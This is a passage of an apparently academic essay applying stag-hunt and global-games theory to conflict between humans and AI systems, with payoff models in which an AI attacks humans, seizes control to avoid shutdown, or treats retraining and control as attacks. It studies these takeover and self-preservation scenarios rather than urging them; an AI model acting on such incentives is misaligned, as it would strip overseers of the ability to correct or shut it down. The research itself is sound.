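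The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which humans attack with probability 0.67 and the AI attacks with probability 0.8. As in the original example, each figure is the probability of attack that leaves the other side indifferent between attacking and not attacking, rather than a forecast. Peace can therefore survive considerable suspicion, since humans do better to leave the AI alone unless they think it is more than 80 percent likely to attack, and the AI does better to leave humans alone unless it thinks they are more than 67 percent likely to attack.

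The payoffs are a much better reason for pessimism. They imply that humans would lose four times as much by attacking a peaceful AI as by being caught off guard instead of fighting back. That is hard to believe if being caught off guard could mean extinction. If being caught off guard were worth −3500 to humans instead of 0, their cutoff would rise to 2/3, the two products would be equal, and neither equilibrium would be risk-dominant. At any lower value, mutual attack would be risk-dominant. Economic dependence can therefore create a peaceful equilibrium without making it risk-dominant.

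### When the AI is too strong or too weak

An AI that could win easily would have little reason to keep the peace. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) suggested to Salib that the dilemma disappears if one side knows it can win, because it can then take everything, though with some losses. Salib agreed, but said winning might destroy so much that the victor would have been better off not fighting.

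A very strong AI changes two of the payoffs. It gains more by attacking peaceful humans, because it expects to win easily, and it loses less if humans attack, because they can't do it much harm. Its choice then depends almost entirely on whether it gets more from attacking than from peace, so reassurance from humans makes little difference. At the other extreme, an AI that people can switch off at will gains nothing by attacking. Salib and Goldstein put GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in this category.

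They think only an extremely powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. It would need to win with almost no risk and small losses, before people could destroy the resources it wanted. It would also have to gain nothing from trading with people. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by leaving some work to them, because it can then spend its time on something more valuable.

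This argument assumes that keeping people alive doesn't use up something the AI needs more than their work. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if, for example, energy were the main limit on what an AI could do, sustaining people might take more energy than their work was worth. In the example of deep dependence, an attack gives the AI 3000 partly because it would lose its human workers. If robots could do the same maintenance, that payoff might rise above 4000, and mutual attack would again be the only equilibrium.

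### When the AI would accept being shut down

An AI's willingness to fight also depends on its goals. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a fixed reward in each period it keeps running. Humans shut it down with probability p in each period unless it first seizes control, which subtracts C from its total reward once. The AI values a reward one period later at γ (gamma) times the same reward now, so an AI with a γ close to 1 gives the future a lot of weight.

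If the reward is 1 per period, staying under human control is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) to the AI. Seizing control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, since Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds and uses up the first period. The AI therefore gains by seizing control if

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

If γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1 percent in each period, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up nearly 49 periods' reward to be safe from shutdown.

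Saklakov then lets humans choose whether to trust the AI or pre-empt it, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. He calls this an assurance game or security dilemma, and concludes that peace can be an equilibrium only if the AI would lose by seizing control. If it would lose nothing, humans will expect a takeover and try to shut it down first.

He treats the AI's incentive to fight as fixed in this game, though he notes it could increase if the AI expected an attack. But the incentive depends on p, which humans can change. If they cut the chance of shutdown from 1 percent per period to 0.1 percent, the most reward the AI would give up for control falls from 48.75 to about 8. If they give up shutdown entirely, it falls to −1. Seizing control would then leave the AI worse off even if it required no other sacrifice, because the AI would lose a period's reward and be no safer.

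If "trust" means a promise never to shut the AI down, even Saklakov's misaligned AI could be in a stag hunt. It would prefer peace if humans kept the promise, but would rather fight if they were about to break it and fighting gave it some chance of survival. But this AI only wants to keep running. An AI that also wanted the resources people use, as in Salib and Goldstein's model, might attack humans who posed no threat to it.

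By contrast, Saklakov models an aligned AI, whose goals match those of its developers, as losing so much from confrontation that it never fights, however likely shutdown is. This removes the violent equilibrium and leaves only the peaceful one, provided that humans know the AI is aligned.

An AI that shares people's aims has a reason to accept even a mistaken shutdown, because people are better off if it accepts than if it starts a war. The earlier finding that players who value each other's payoffs as much as their own can still get stuck in joint defence doesn't apply here, because it depended on the pair doing worse when only one player cooperated than when neither did. A stag hunt needs an AI that is peaceful when left alone but resists when attacked, which rules out both an AI designed to accept correction and one that would attack anyway.

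### What counts as defending

Salib and Goldstein count shutting down, retraining and controlling an AI as human attacks. Developers routinely do all three, so under this definition almost any normal supervision is a refusal to cooperate. The definition makes sense for an AI whose goals differ from its owner's, because each measure prevents the AI from achieving its goals. But it leaves out arrangements in which people keep some control and the AI still does better than it would in a war.

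Salib and Goldstein consider one such arrangement, in which the law protects AI systems from deletion and other extreme treatment. Humans can then exploit the AI or ignore it, and the AI can attack or obey.

| | AI obeys | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| **Humans exploit** | 3500, 1500 | 1000, 1000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does. The AI then gets 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, so it obeys, and the only equilibrium is peaceful but unequal. That equilibrium is also fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent had yielded 3999 in the original game instead of 5000, there would be only 3999 to divide when humans exploit an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1000 of this to obey, and humans would need more than 3000 to prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it, so no division could satisfy both. Salib and Goldstein also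 doubt that an AI would believe a promise of protection that humans would profit from breaking.

Supervision can also be part of cooperation. In the example of deep dependence, suppose that humans leave the AI free to pursue its goals within limits, and that their safeguards are good enough that an AI attack would leave them with 500, the same as if they had attacked too. This lowers their cutoff from 0.2 to 0, so they would have no reason to strike first, however little they trusted the AI.

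The limits would probably make peace less valuable to the AI. If its payoff from peace fell from 4000 to 3100, its cutoff would rise from 1/3 to 5/6, but peace would still be risk-dominant because the two cutoffs would sum to less than 1. If the payoff fell below 3000, the AI would do better by attacking. Whether supervision helps depends on how much protection it provides relative to how much it takes from the AI.

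The choice of moves is also disputed in a stag hunt that the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig proposed in 2025. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) describes it as a game in which humanity and an AGI can each eliminate the other. Totschnig argues that humanity should surrender before the AGI chooses, as long as the chance that the AGI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold. Surrendering first removes the AGI's reason to fear an attack, but it doesn't restrain an AGI that wants to attack anyway.

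*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* calls this model too static because each side can only attack or surrender, and moves only once. The criticism is fair, but the players could still be in a stag hunt. Even if people showed that they were willing to cooperate while keeping their defences, an AI that saw this would still have to decide whether to rely on their cooperation.

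### Who the players are

Under current law, the decision whether to attack an AI starts with the company that owns it, not with humanity collectively. Salib told Filan that, to a first approximation, the law lets the owner's payoffs determine what everyone does. The company gets the benefit of replacing an AI, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on other people, so the company could gain by attacking even when humanity as a whole would lose.

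A company may well profit from replacing a peaceful AI with one whose goals are closer to its own. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. A company that can easily replace the first with the second gains by doing so, even if the first is peaceful, so it doesn't have a stag hunter's preferences. This objection to treating developers and AI systems as stag hunters is serious because it applies even if the company has nothing to fear from the AI.

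A company that would lose its lead to a rival by shutting down its best system might have different payoffs. Suppose that peace is worth 4000 to both the company and the AI, and that attacking a peaceful opponent yields 2000 to the company and 1500 to an AI that still needs the company's computers. If both attack, the company gets 500 and the AI gets 200, and a side that is attacked without fighting back gets nothing. The company then does better by staying peaceful if the AI's chance of doing the same is above 0.2. The AI's cutoff is about 0.07, so peace is strongly risk-dominant. But if the AI could run elsewhere and got 5000 by attacking a peaceful company, peace would no longer be an equilibrium.

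The AI side may not be a single player either. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could be, at least at first. Millions of copies of one system might have identical goals and coordinate so well that they act as one, and the first AGI might draw investment away from others. If several developers build systems with different goals, an agreement with one system won't bind the others.

More players make peace harder even with favourable payoffs. In the example of deep dependence, suppose humans face ten independent AI systems and an attack by any one of them is as bad as an attack by all. Humans need a 20 percent chance that all ten will be peaceful, so they must be about 85 percent sure of each. If an AI similarly faces ten companies or governments, any of which could attack it, it needs a 1/3 chance that all of them will hold back, so it must be about 90 percent sure of each.

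## Uncertainty about the other side's payoffs

In the games so far, both sides know all the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them. A developer and an AI system would probably have to estimate some of the payoffs, and neither could see the other's estimates. In several models, a little of this private uncertainty makes the outcome easier to predict because it removes one of the two equilibria. The one that remains is often joint defence.

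### A safe payoff seen with a small error

Suppose the payoff for defending in the running example is some number s instead of always 3, while the payoffs for joint cooperation and cooperating alone remain 4 and 0. If s is below 0, cooperating is better whatever the other side does, and if s is above 4, defending is better. If s is between 0 and 4, the game is a stag hunt with a cutoff belief of s/4, and it has both equilibria if both sides know s.

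The economists van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied what happens when each side sees the payoffs with a small private error. Games of this kind are known as global games. Suppose that s is equally likely to take any value in a range that extends well below 0 and well above 4. Each side measures it, and each measurement is off by up to 0.1 in either direction, independently of the other side's error. The reasoning then goes as follows:

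1. A side that measures more than 4 defends, because it expects more than 4 from doing so.
2. A side that measures exactly 4 thinks the other's measurement is as likely to be higher as lower. If it is higher, the other side will defend. The chance of cooperation is therefore at most 1/2, and cooperating is worth at most 2, while defending is worth 4.
3. Both sides must therefore also defend when they measure slightly less than 4. If all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely, they must defend at anything above about 3.85.
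4. Each side can work this out about the other, so the same argument applies again at 3.85. It lowers the limit to about 3.73, then to 3.62, and so on. It works as long as the limit is above 2, because cooperating at the limit is worth at most 2.

The same reasoning works upwards from 0. A side that measures less than 0 cooperates, so a side that measures 0 thinks the other has at least an even chance of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth at least 2, and the range in which both sides must cooperate expands until it also reaches 2. Each side therefore cooperates if it measures less than 2 and defends if it measures more. Smaller measurement errors make the steps shorter, but the two chains of reasoning still meet at 2.

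At s = 2 the cutoff is 1/2, so this is also where joint defence becomes risk-dominant. Joint cooperation remains payoff-dominant until s reaches 4. Between 2 and 4, which includes the original example, both sides defend although both would prefer joint cooperation. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that, as the errors shrink towards zero, players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-move games generally. The even odds here come from the players' information, whereas Harsanyi and Selten had to assume that players start from a particular set of expectations.

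A side that measures 3 is influenced by what would happen at 4, even though it knows that s is at most 3.1 and is therefore certain that joint cooperation would be better. This is because the other side may have measured 3.2, and a side that measured 3.2 would have to allow for a measurement of 3.4. Five such steps lead from 3 to 4. In a companion paper, *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) attribute the result to a lack of common knowledge. Both sides know that the game is a stag hunt, but for this to be common knowledge, each would also have to know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

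Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) produces a similar effect with messages. Suppose that defending usually pays 5, which makes it the better move whatever the other side does, but occasionally pays 3, and that only A learns which. If it pays 3, A's computer sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. If B receives nothing, B concludes that defending probably pays 5, and defends. If A's computer sends one message and gets no reply, either the message or the reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because B's computer replies only if the message arrives. A therefore thinks B is more likely than not to defend, and with a cutoff of 3/4, A defends too. The same argument then applies to B after one message, to A after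 two, and so on, so both sides would defend even after a hundred confirmations. With a cutoff of 0.4 the argument would fail, because A would cooperate even if the chance of B cooperating were slightly below half.

With more players, uncertainty favours defence more strongly. Suppose ten hunters each estimate how many hares are in the forest, and the stag hunt needs all ten. A hunter at the switching point thinks his estimate is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth. He therefore sees only a 1 in 10 chance that the other nine all have lower estimates and stay. Cooperating is then worth 0.4 on average, so the hunters stay only if a hare is worth less than that. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) proved that a single outcome survives in a much wider class of games with many players and moves, but which one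 survives may depend on fine details of the errors in the players' estimates.

### What the result depends on

The argument works only if each side thinks the other's measurement is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. Public information can make this false. Suppose a public report puts s at about 3, and both sides trust it much more than their own measurements. A side that measures 3.9 will think its measurement is probably too high and that the other side probably measured less. The chain that starts at 4 may then stop almost at once. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, credit this point to Stephen Morris, Hyun Song Shin and Christian Hellwig, who found that the equilibrium is unique only if private information is precise enough compared with public information.

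Players may also learn from things that depend on what others do, such as market prices. According to *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2013), this often gives a global game several equilibria again, although some predictions hold in all of them.

The even odds also depend on both sides interpreting the measurements the same way. Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008), in *Investor Sentiments*, drop this assumption and let each player hold its own belief about how likely the other is to be more optimistic. In the running example, suppose each side assigns probability q to the other having the lower measurement of s, and so more reason to cooperate. Cooperating at the switching point is then worth 4q instead of 2, so the switching point moves to 4q, however small the measurement errors are. If q is 0.8, both sides cooperate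 up to s = 3.2, a range that includes the value of s in the original example.

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a more general result in 2007. Roughly, if players can imagine payoffs that would make any given move dominant, then for any move a rational player could justify, a small change in the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs can make it the only justifiable move. Both moves in a stag hunt are justifiable, so slight uncertainty can select either cooperation or defence. To tell which, an observer would need to know many levels of the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. The case for risk dominance is strongest when both sides measure the same quantity, make similar errors and know this about each other.

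Van Damme and Carlsson give an example in which the doubts are unrelated. Each hunter independently has a small chance of coming across an unusually tempting hare. In the running example, a hunter who sees no such hare can still stay at his post if the other's chance of seeing one is at most 1/4. One hunter's temptation is no evidence about the other's, so a small doubt does not spread, and both equilibria remain. Harsanyi had shown in 1973 that small independent doubts about payoffs generally do not eliminate any equilibria.

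### How fear spreads through types

Independent doubts can still remove the peaceful equilibrium if they are large enough. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows this in a model of two countries that each decide whether to arm. If neither arms, both get 0. A country that arms pays a cost c and gains μ (mu) if the other has not armed. A country that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. Each country knows its own cost but not the other's, and the two costs are independent.

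A country whose cost is below μ arms whatever it expects the other to do. A country with a higher cost has the preferences of a stag hunter. A country that thinks the other will arm with probability q should arm if its own cost is below

(1 − q)μ + qd.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, μ is 0.1 and d is 15. Only 1 percent of possible opponents would arm regardless of what they expected the other country to do. That 1 percent risk of facing an armed opponent is enough to make any country with a cost below 0.249 arm, which brings the share that arms to 2.5 percent. The higher risk leads more countries to arm, and the share climbs to 4.7 percent, then 8, 13, 20, 31, 48, 72 and finally 100 percent. In the only equilibrium, both countries are certain to arm.

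Baliga and Sjöström call the condition for this the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the share of possible opponents with a cost below c, the condition is that

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

When the condition holds, any value of μ above zero makes an arms race certain, however few countries would arm regardless. When it fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which countries sometimes stay unarmed. The condition holds if costs are evenly distributed or if low costs are more common than high ones. It fails if low costs are rare enough. For example, if the share of countries with a cost below c were (c/10)² and μ were 1, the share that would arm regardless would again be 1 percent, but arming would stop spreading at about 1.4 percent. Both countries arming would still be an equilibrium, but not the only one.

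Countries can arm even when peace is risk-dominant. Suppose both countries in the first example happen to have a cost of 9. Each would lose 8.9 by arming alone and 6 by being the only one not to arm, so the cutoff is about 0.4, and peace is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. They still arm because neither knows the other's cost. This requires substantial uncertainty, because the multiplier condition would fail if each country were nearly sure that the other's cost was close to 9.

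Baliga and Sjöström's model is a version of what the strategist Thomas Schelling in 1960 called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may fire first out of fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot. Schelling's formal model relied on false alarms from an imperfect warning system, whereas Baliga and Sjöström's relies on doubt about what the other side wants.

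### How talk can restore peace

The two sides may be able to reduce doubt about each other's preferences by talking, even if nothing binds them to what they say. The difficulty, which Aumann identified, is that each country wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that messages can still be informative, because countries differ in how much they value knowing what the other will do.

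In their equilibrium, each country says "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to arm. The table applies their equations to the example with evenly spread costs.

| Type | Cost of arming | Share | Message | When it stays unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 1.02 | 10% | Dove | Never |
| Fairly tough | 1.02 to 1.82 | 8% | Hawk | If the other also says Hawk |
| Normal | Above 1.82 | 82% | Dove | If the other also says Dove |

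A very tough country says Dove because that gives it an 82 percent chance of facing an unarmed opponent, compared with 8 percent if it says Hawk. A fairly tough country cares more about matching the other's move, so it says Hawk, which guarantees a match. A normal country finds arming expensive, so it says Dove and accepts some risk. If both countries say Dove, each faces about an 11 percent chance that the other is very tough.

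When both countries say "Dove", neither can be fairly tough, so fear no longer spreads through the fairly tough countries to the normal ones. Both countries stay unarmed about two-thirds of the time, whereas without talk they never would. If μ falls to 0.01, so that only 0.1 percent of countries would arm regardless, the figure rises to about 88 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as μ approaches zero.

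Peace on these terms exposes normal countries to betrayal. In the example, one country arms alone about a sixth of the time. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, with this kind of talk, every equilibrium has some chance of this outcome unless an arms race is certain. They compare the very tough type to Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. Even so, every type expects to do better with talk than without it.

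Talk makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. The countries could ignore each other's messages and arm. In a second informative equilibrium, both stay unarmed only about half the time, even when hardly any country would arm whatever the other did. Talk cannot help if the danger comes from false alarms, or if striking first is so valuable that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Experiments with public and private information

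Heinemann and colleagues tested the theory of global games with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In each of 25 sessions, 15 people chose 160 times between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50 points, and a risky one. The risky option paid Y, a number between 10 and 90, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The required number fell as Y rose. In the harder version, it was ten people when Y was 40 and five when Y was 60. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions. In the other 12, each person saw a private signal of Y that could be off by up to 10.

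Most people took the risky option only above some threshold, so a lower threshold means more cooperation. The table gives first-time participants' average thresholds in the last four rounds with each safe payoff.

| Safe payoff | Version | Payoff-dominant threshold | Prediction with private signals | Observed, private | Observed, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Easier | 20 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
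| 20 | Harder | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | Easier | 50 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | Harder | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

The prediction was good when the safe option paid 20 and too pessimistic when it paid 50. Public information made people somewhat more willing to take the risk, but their behaviour did not become erratic even though there were several equilibria. In 24 of 26 cases with public information, a single value of Y separated the failures from the successes. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), describes the differences between public and private information as small.

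With public information, people chose roughly as if they thought each of the others had a 2/3 chance of taking the risk, although Heinemann and colleagues arrived at that figure after seeing the data. They also cite earlier experiments in which people reasoned through at most three levels of beliefs about beliefs. However, the chain from 3 to 4 in the running example takes five levels with errors of 0.1 and fifty with errors of 0.01.

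In Szkup and Trevino's *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (2020), pairs of students chose between a safe option and a risky one that cost 18 and usually paid a prize only if both chose it. The experiment varied how precise their private signals about the prize were. Both would gain by taking the risk together whenever the prize was above 18, but a student who thought the other was equally likely to choose either option would want a prize of at least 36. In theory, the prize at which students start taking the risk should rise towards 36 as the signals become more precise.

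| Typical error in the signal | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| None | No single prediction | 22.1 |

Precise signals had the opposite of the predicted effect, and when signals had no error, more than three-quarters of the students used the payoff-dominant threshold of 18. Szkup and Trevino asked other students for their beliefs and found them too optimistic about their partners when signals were precise and too pessimistic when signals were vague. This resembles Izmalkov and Yildiz's model, in which optimism about the other side moves the switching point. Each student kept the same partner for 50 rounds, which might have helped them cooperate, but thresholds were similarly low in a check where students had precise signals and a new partner every round.

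*When less information is good enough* (Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown, 2018) reports the closest test of the running example. Its payoffs are those of the example multiplied by 100, with 100 added. In the example's units, the theory predicts that people with private signals will switch to the safe option at 2. Over 100 rounds, play instead moved towards the payoff-dominant threshold of 4, with both public and private signals. Van Huyck and colleagues suspect that this has more to do with peculiarities of their design than with any general superiority of payoff dominance. Heinemann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter in which people settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium with both kinds of information.

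The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that a tiny private error is enough to destroy cooperation among people. Large errors do more harm, and a developer's estimate of an AI system's payoffs could be very inaccurate.

### What developers and an AI would have to doubt

The global-games argument applies only if a developer and an AI system are each privately estimating something that affects both of them, such as how much a conflict would destroy. Each must also think that the other's estimate might be high or low enough to settle the other's choice. In the earlier example of deep economic dependence, the AI got 4000 from peace and 3000 from attacking peaceful humans. If robots might be able to replace human workers, neither side could be sure that the second figure was below 4000. A trusted public assessment of what the robots could do might restore the peaceful equilibrium.

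Baliga and Sjöström point out that fear cannot spread through types if one side's preferences are common knowledge. For it to spread here, the developer would have to be unsure how much the AI gains from peace, and the AI would have to be unsure how much the developer gains from replacing it. In the example with evenly spread costs, suppose everyone knew one country's cost. If that cost was above 0.249, as it would be 97.5 percent of the time, there would be an equilibrium in which that country stayed unarmed and the other did too, unless the other was one of the 1 percent that would arm regardless. A developer that could reliably identify an AI's goals might therefore make peace possible even if the AI remained unsure about the developer, provided the AI's goals favoured peace and the AI knew the developer could identify them.

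There would also have to be intermediate types. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their model with one by Andrew Kydd, in which states are either greedy or only want security. If greedy states are rare enough in Kydd's model, the others have no reason to arm. How rare they must be depends on the stakes. The developer that stood to lose 96 by cooperating alone had a cutoff of 0.99, so a 2 percent chance that the system would attack regardless would make the developer defend. A system that knew this would also defend, without a long chain of reasoning.

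Uncertainty can also favour cooperation, but only if one side might cooperate even with an opponent sure to defend. In the global game, that possibility comes from values of s below 0. Without them, joint defence would be an equilibrium at every value of s, while the reasoning that starts from values above 4 would still rule out cooperation above 2. Baliga and Sjöström's model has no type that would stay unarmed against an armed opponent, so both countries arming is always an equilibrium. Among AI systems, the corresponding type could be one that accepts being shut down. If developers thought they might be facing one, those with low cutoffs would have a reason to cooperate, which would give less trusting AI systems a reason to do the same.

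## Rare mistakes in a large population

In the global-games argument, players have to reason about each other's estimates many steps deep. Another body of theory often predicts the same outcome for players who hardly reason at all. They belong to a large population, respond to what others did recently, and occasionally make mistakes. The population would settle permanently at one equilibrium if nobody made mistakes, but mistakes eventually move it to the other equilibrium and back, and theorists can work out how much time it spends at each.

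### Counting mistakes

Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, set out the best-known model of this kind. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives a slightly different version, applied here to 100 players with the payoffs of the running example. In each period, everyone plays everyone else. Some players then get a chance to change their move and choose the best reply to what the others have just done, without trying to predict what the others will do next. With a small probability e, a player makes the opposite move by mistake. These mistakes are independent of each other and can stand for slips, deliberate experiments or newcomers who don't know how the group has been playing.

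The cutoff is 3/4, so a player does better by cooperating if at least 75 of the other 99 do. Suppose everyone cooperates and then 24 players defend by mistake. Each remaining cooperator still sees 75 others cooperating and has no reason to change, and the 24 go back to cooperating when they next revise their moves. But if 25 players make the mistake, each remaining cooperator sees only 74 others cooperating and does better by defending. If enough of them revise before the 25 switch back, everyone ends up defending. Getting from joint defence to joint cooperation takes 75 mistakes.

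When each player's chance of a mistake, e, is small, the chance of 25 independent mistakes is roughly proportional to e²⁵, so the average wait before cooperation collapses grows like (1/e)²⁵. The average wait before it returns grows like (1/e)⁷⁵. Rarer mistakes lengthen both waits, but the second far more. The population therefore spends roughly e⁵⁰ of its time cooperating. If each player makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, that share is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

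An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the mistake rate does. *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* traces this idea to a 1990 paper by Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young. Here, joint defence is the only stochastically stable outcome. This holds wherever the population starts, because mistakes can eventually take it from any state to any other.

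The same count works for any symmetric stag hunt. The risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, so in a large population leaving it takes more mistakes than reaching it, and it survives. This can favour cooperation. If joint cooperation gave a payoff of 7 instead of 4, it would take 57 mistakes to end cooperation and 43 to start it, and joint cooperation would be stochastically stable.

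Young published a similar result in 1993 for players with different roles, such as buyers and sellers. As Weidenholzer describes the model, one player from each group plays each period, after seeing an incomplete sample of recent play. In games with two moves on each side, the risk-dominant convention again prevails in the long run.

These counts assume that players make mistakes independently. If a single cause could make most of the players err at once, as it might with copies of one AI system, the difference between 25 and 75 mistakes would matter much less.

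### How long the long run is

A stochastically stable outcome may take an extremely long time to appear. The table shows the average time a population with the running example's payoffs would wait for enough players to make a mistake in the same period. The waits would be shorter if players corrected their mistakes slowly, because mistakes from different periods could then add up.

| Players | Mistake rate | Mistakes to end cooperation | Average wait (periods) | Mistakes to end defence | Average wait (periods) |
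|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 3 | 14 | 7 | 110,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 3 | 8,800 | 7 | 860 billion |
| 100 | 10% | 25 | 76,000 | 75 | About 10⁵³ |
| 100 | 1% | 25 | About 10²⁷ | 75 | About 10¹²⁷ |

If a period lasts a day, cooperation among ten players with a mistake rate of 1 percent would last about 24 years before collapsing and take more than two billion years to return. The theory gives a group like this a useful warning about cooperation, but it gives almost no practical guidance for 100 players with the same mistake rate, because either outcome would last far longer than the universe has existed. If 80 of the 100 start as cooperators, the group will almost certainly keep cooperating for as long as anyone could watch, even though joint cooperation is not stochastically stable.

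Mailath and colleagues recognised this problem. According to Weidenholzer, they gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient. It has so many users that they are very unlikely to replace it within any reasonable time by switching independently.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines what a large population does if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But change can be much faster if people deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 players stand in a circle and each plays only with the two people beside them. A cooperator with one defending neighbour averages 2 and would get 3 by defending, so a single mistake can end cooperation. If a neighbour revises before the mistaken player does, the two defenders give each other a reason to continue, and defence spreads around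 the circle in both directions.

Returning to cooperation would take at least 50 mistakes, because defection can spread again from any two adjacent defectors who remain. With a mistake rate of 1 percent, the 100 players make about one mistake per period, so cooperation would soon collapse. If each player instead had k neighbours on each side, k adjacent mistakes would be enough to start the spread, however many players there were.

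Cooperation can spread in the same way when it is risk-dominant. If joint cooperation had a payoff of 7, a player with one cooperating neighbour would average 3.5 from cooperating, and a single mistake could switch the whole circle from defence to cooperation. In a game with two moves, local interaction therefore changes how quickly the long-run equilibrium is reached, but not which equilibrium it is. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that the risk-dominant outcome is stochastically stable on any network, provided that players choose best replies and all make mistakes at the same rate.

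With three moves, however, the winner can depend on who meets whom. In an example of Young's that Weidenholzer analyses, one equilibrium pays each player 8 and another pays each player 7. A large population in which everyone meets everyone settles on the equilibrium that pays 7, while players on a circle settle on the one that pays 8.

The shape of the network affects how easily and how fast a move spreads. Morris (2001), in *Contagion*, found that a move spreads most easily from a few players to everyone when the number of people within n steps of a player doesn't grow exponentially with n. That number grows slowly on a circle, and very quickly in a network where each person's contacts mostly know different people. Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, similarly found that convergence is slow in well-connected networks, such as random ones, and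 fast in poorly connected ones that resemble a line or a grid.

A move that doesn't spread by itself can still take over quickly if it can advance in stages. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, showed that change is faster when the population can settle in stable states along the way. On a grid where each player has four neighbours and defends if at least two of them do, a small block of defenders persists but doesn't grow. One further mistake at its edge can add a whole row. The population never needs more than two mistakes at a time, so as the mistake rate e falls, the wait grows only like (1/e)², however large the grid is.

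### Which mistakes players make

The count of 25 against 75 determines which equilibrium wins only if a mistake is about as likely in a cooperating population as in a defending one. Bergin and Lipman (1996) questioned this assumption in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. If mistakes are experiments, people who get the highest payoff have little reason to experiment, while people in joint defence might try cooperating in the hope of a higher payoff. If mistakes are errors of calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations.

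Suppose players make mistakes at rate e in a defending population and at the lower rate eᵃ, where a is greater than 1, in a cooperating one. The chance of 25 mistakes among cooperators is then proportional to e²⁵ᵃ, and the chance of 75 mistakes among defenders is proportional to e⁷⁵. If a is greater than 3, cooperation is harder to leave and becomes the stochastically stable outcome. For example, if defenders make mistakes 10 percent of the time, cooperators would have to make them less than roughly 0.1 percent of the time. In Bergin and Lipman's example, where the cutoff is 0.6, a only has to exceed 3/2.

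A fixed ratio between the two mistake rates is not enough for cooperation to win. If cooperators always made mistakes a tenth as often as defenders, joint defence would still win as mistakes became rarer, because the number of mistakes needed to end each equilibrium would eventually matter more than the ratio. At a mistake rate of 1 percent among defenders, cooperators would have to err about 10,000 times less often for cooperation to last longer than joint defence.

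Bergin and Lipman proved a much more general result. For any division of long-run time among the outcomes that are stable without mistakes, there are arbitrarily small mistake rates that lead to almost exactly that division. Adding rare mistakes therefore does not narrow down the possible outcomes unless there is some reason to restrict how the rates vary. They argue that only a theory of why mistakes happen could settle whether cooperators really do make fewer mistakes or whether mistakes are pure noise and should be equally common everywhere.

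The result also depends on which mistakes are possible. Weidenholzer explains that Kim and Wong showed that adding a move nobody would choose deliberately can reverse the prediction. Suppose the running example has a third move whose user always loses 900, and that a defender who meets this user loses 600 while a cooperator loses 300. If everyone is defending and one player makes this move by mistake, the others average −3.09 by defending and −3.03 by cooperating. A single mistake can therefore lead everyone to cooperate, while ending cooperation still takes 25 mistakes.

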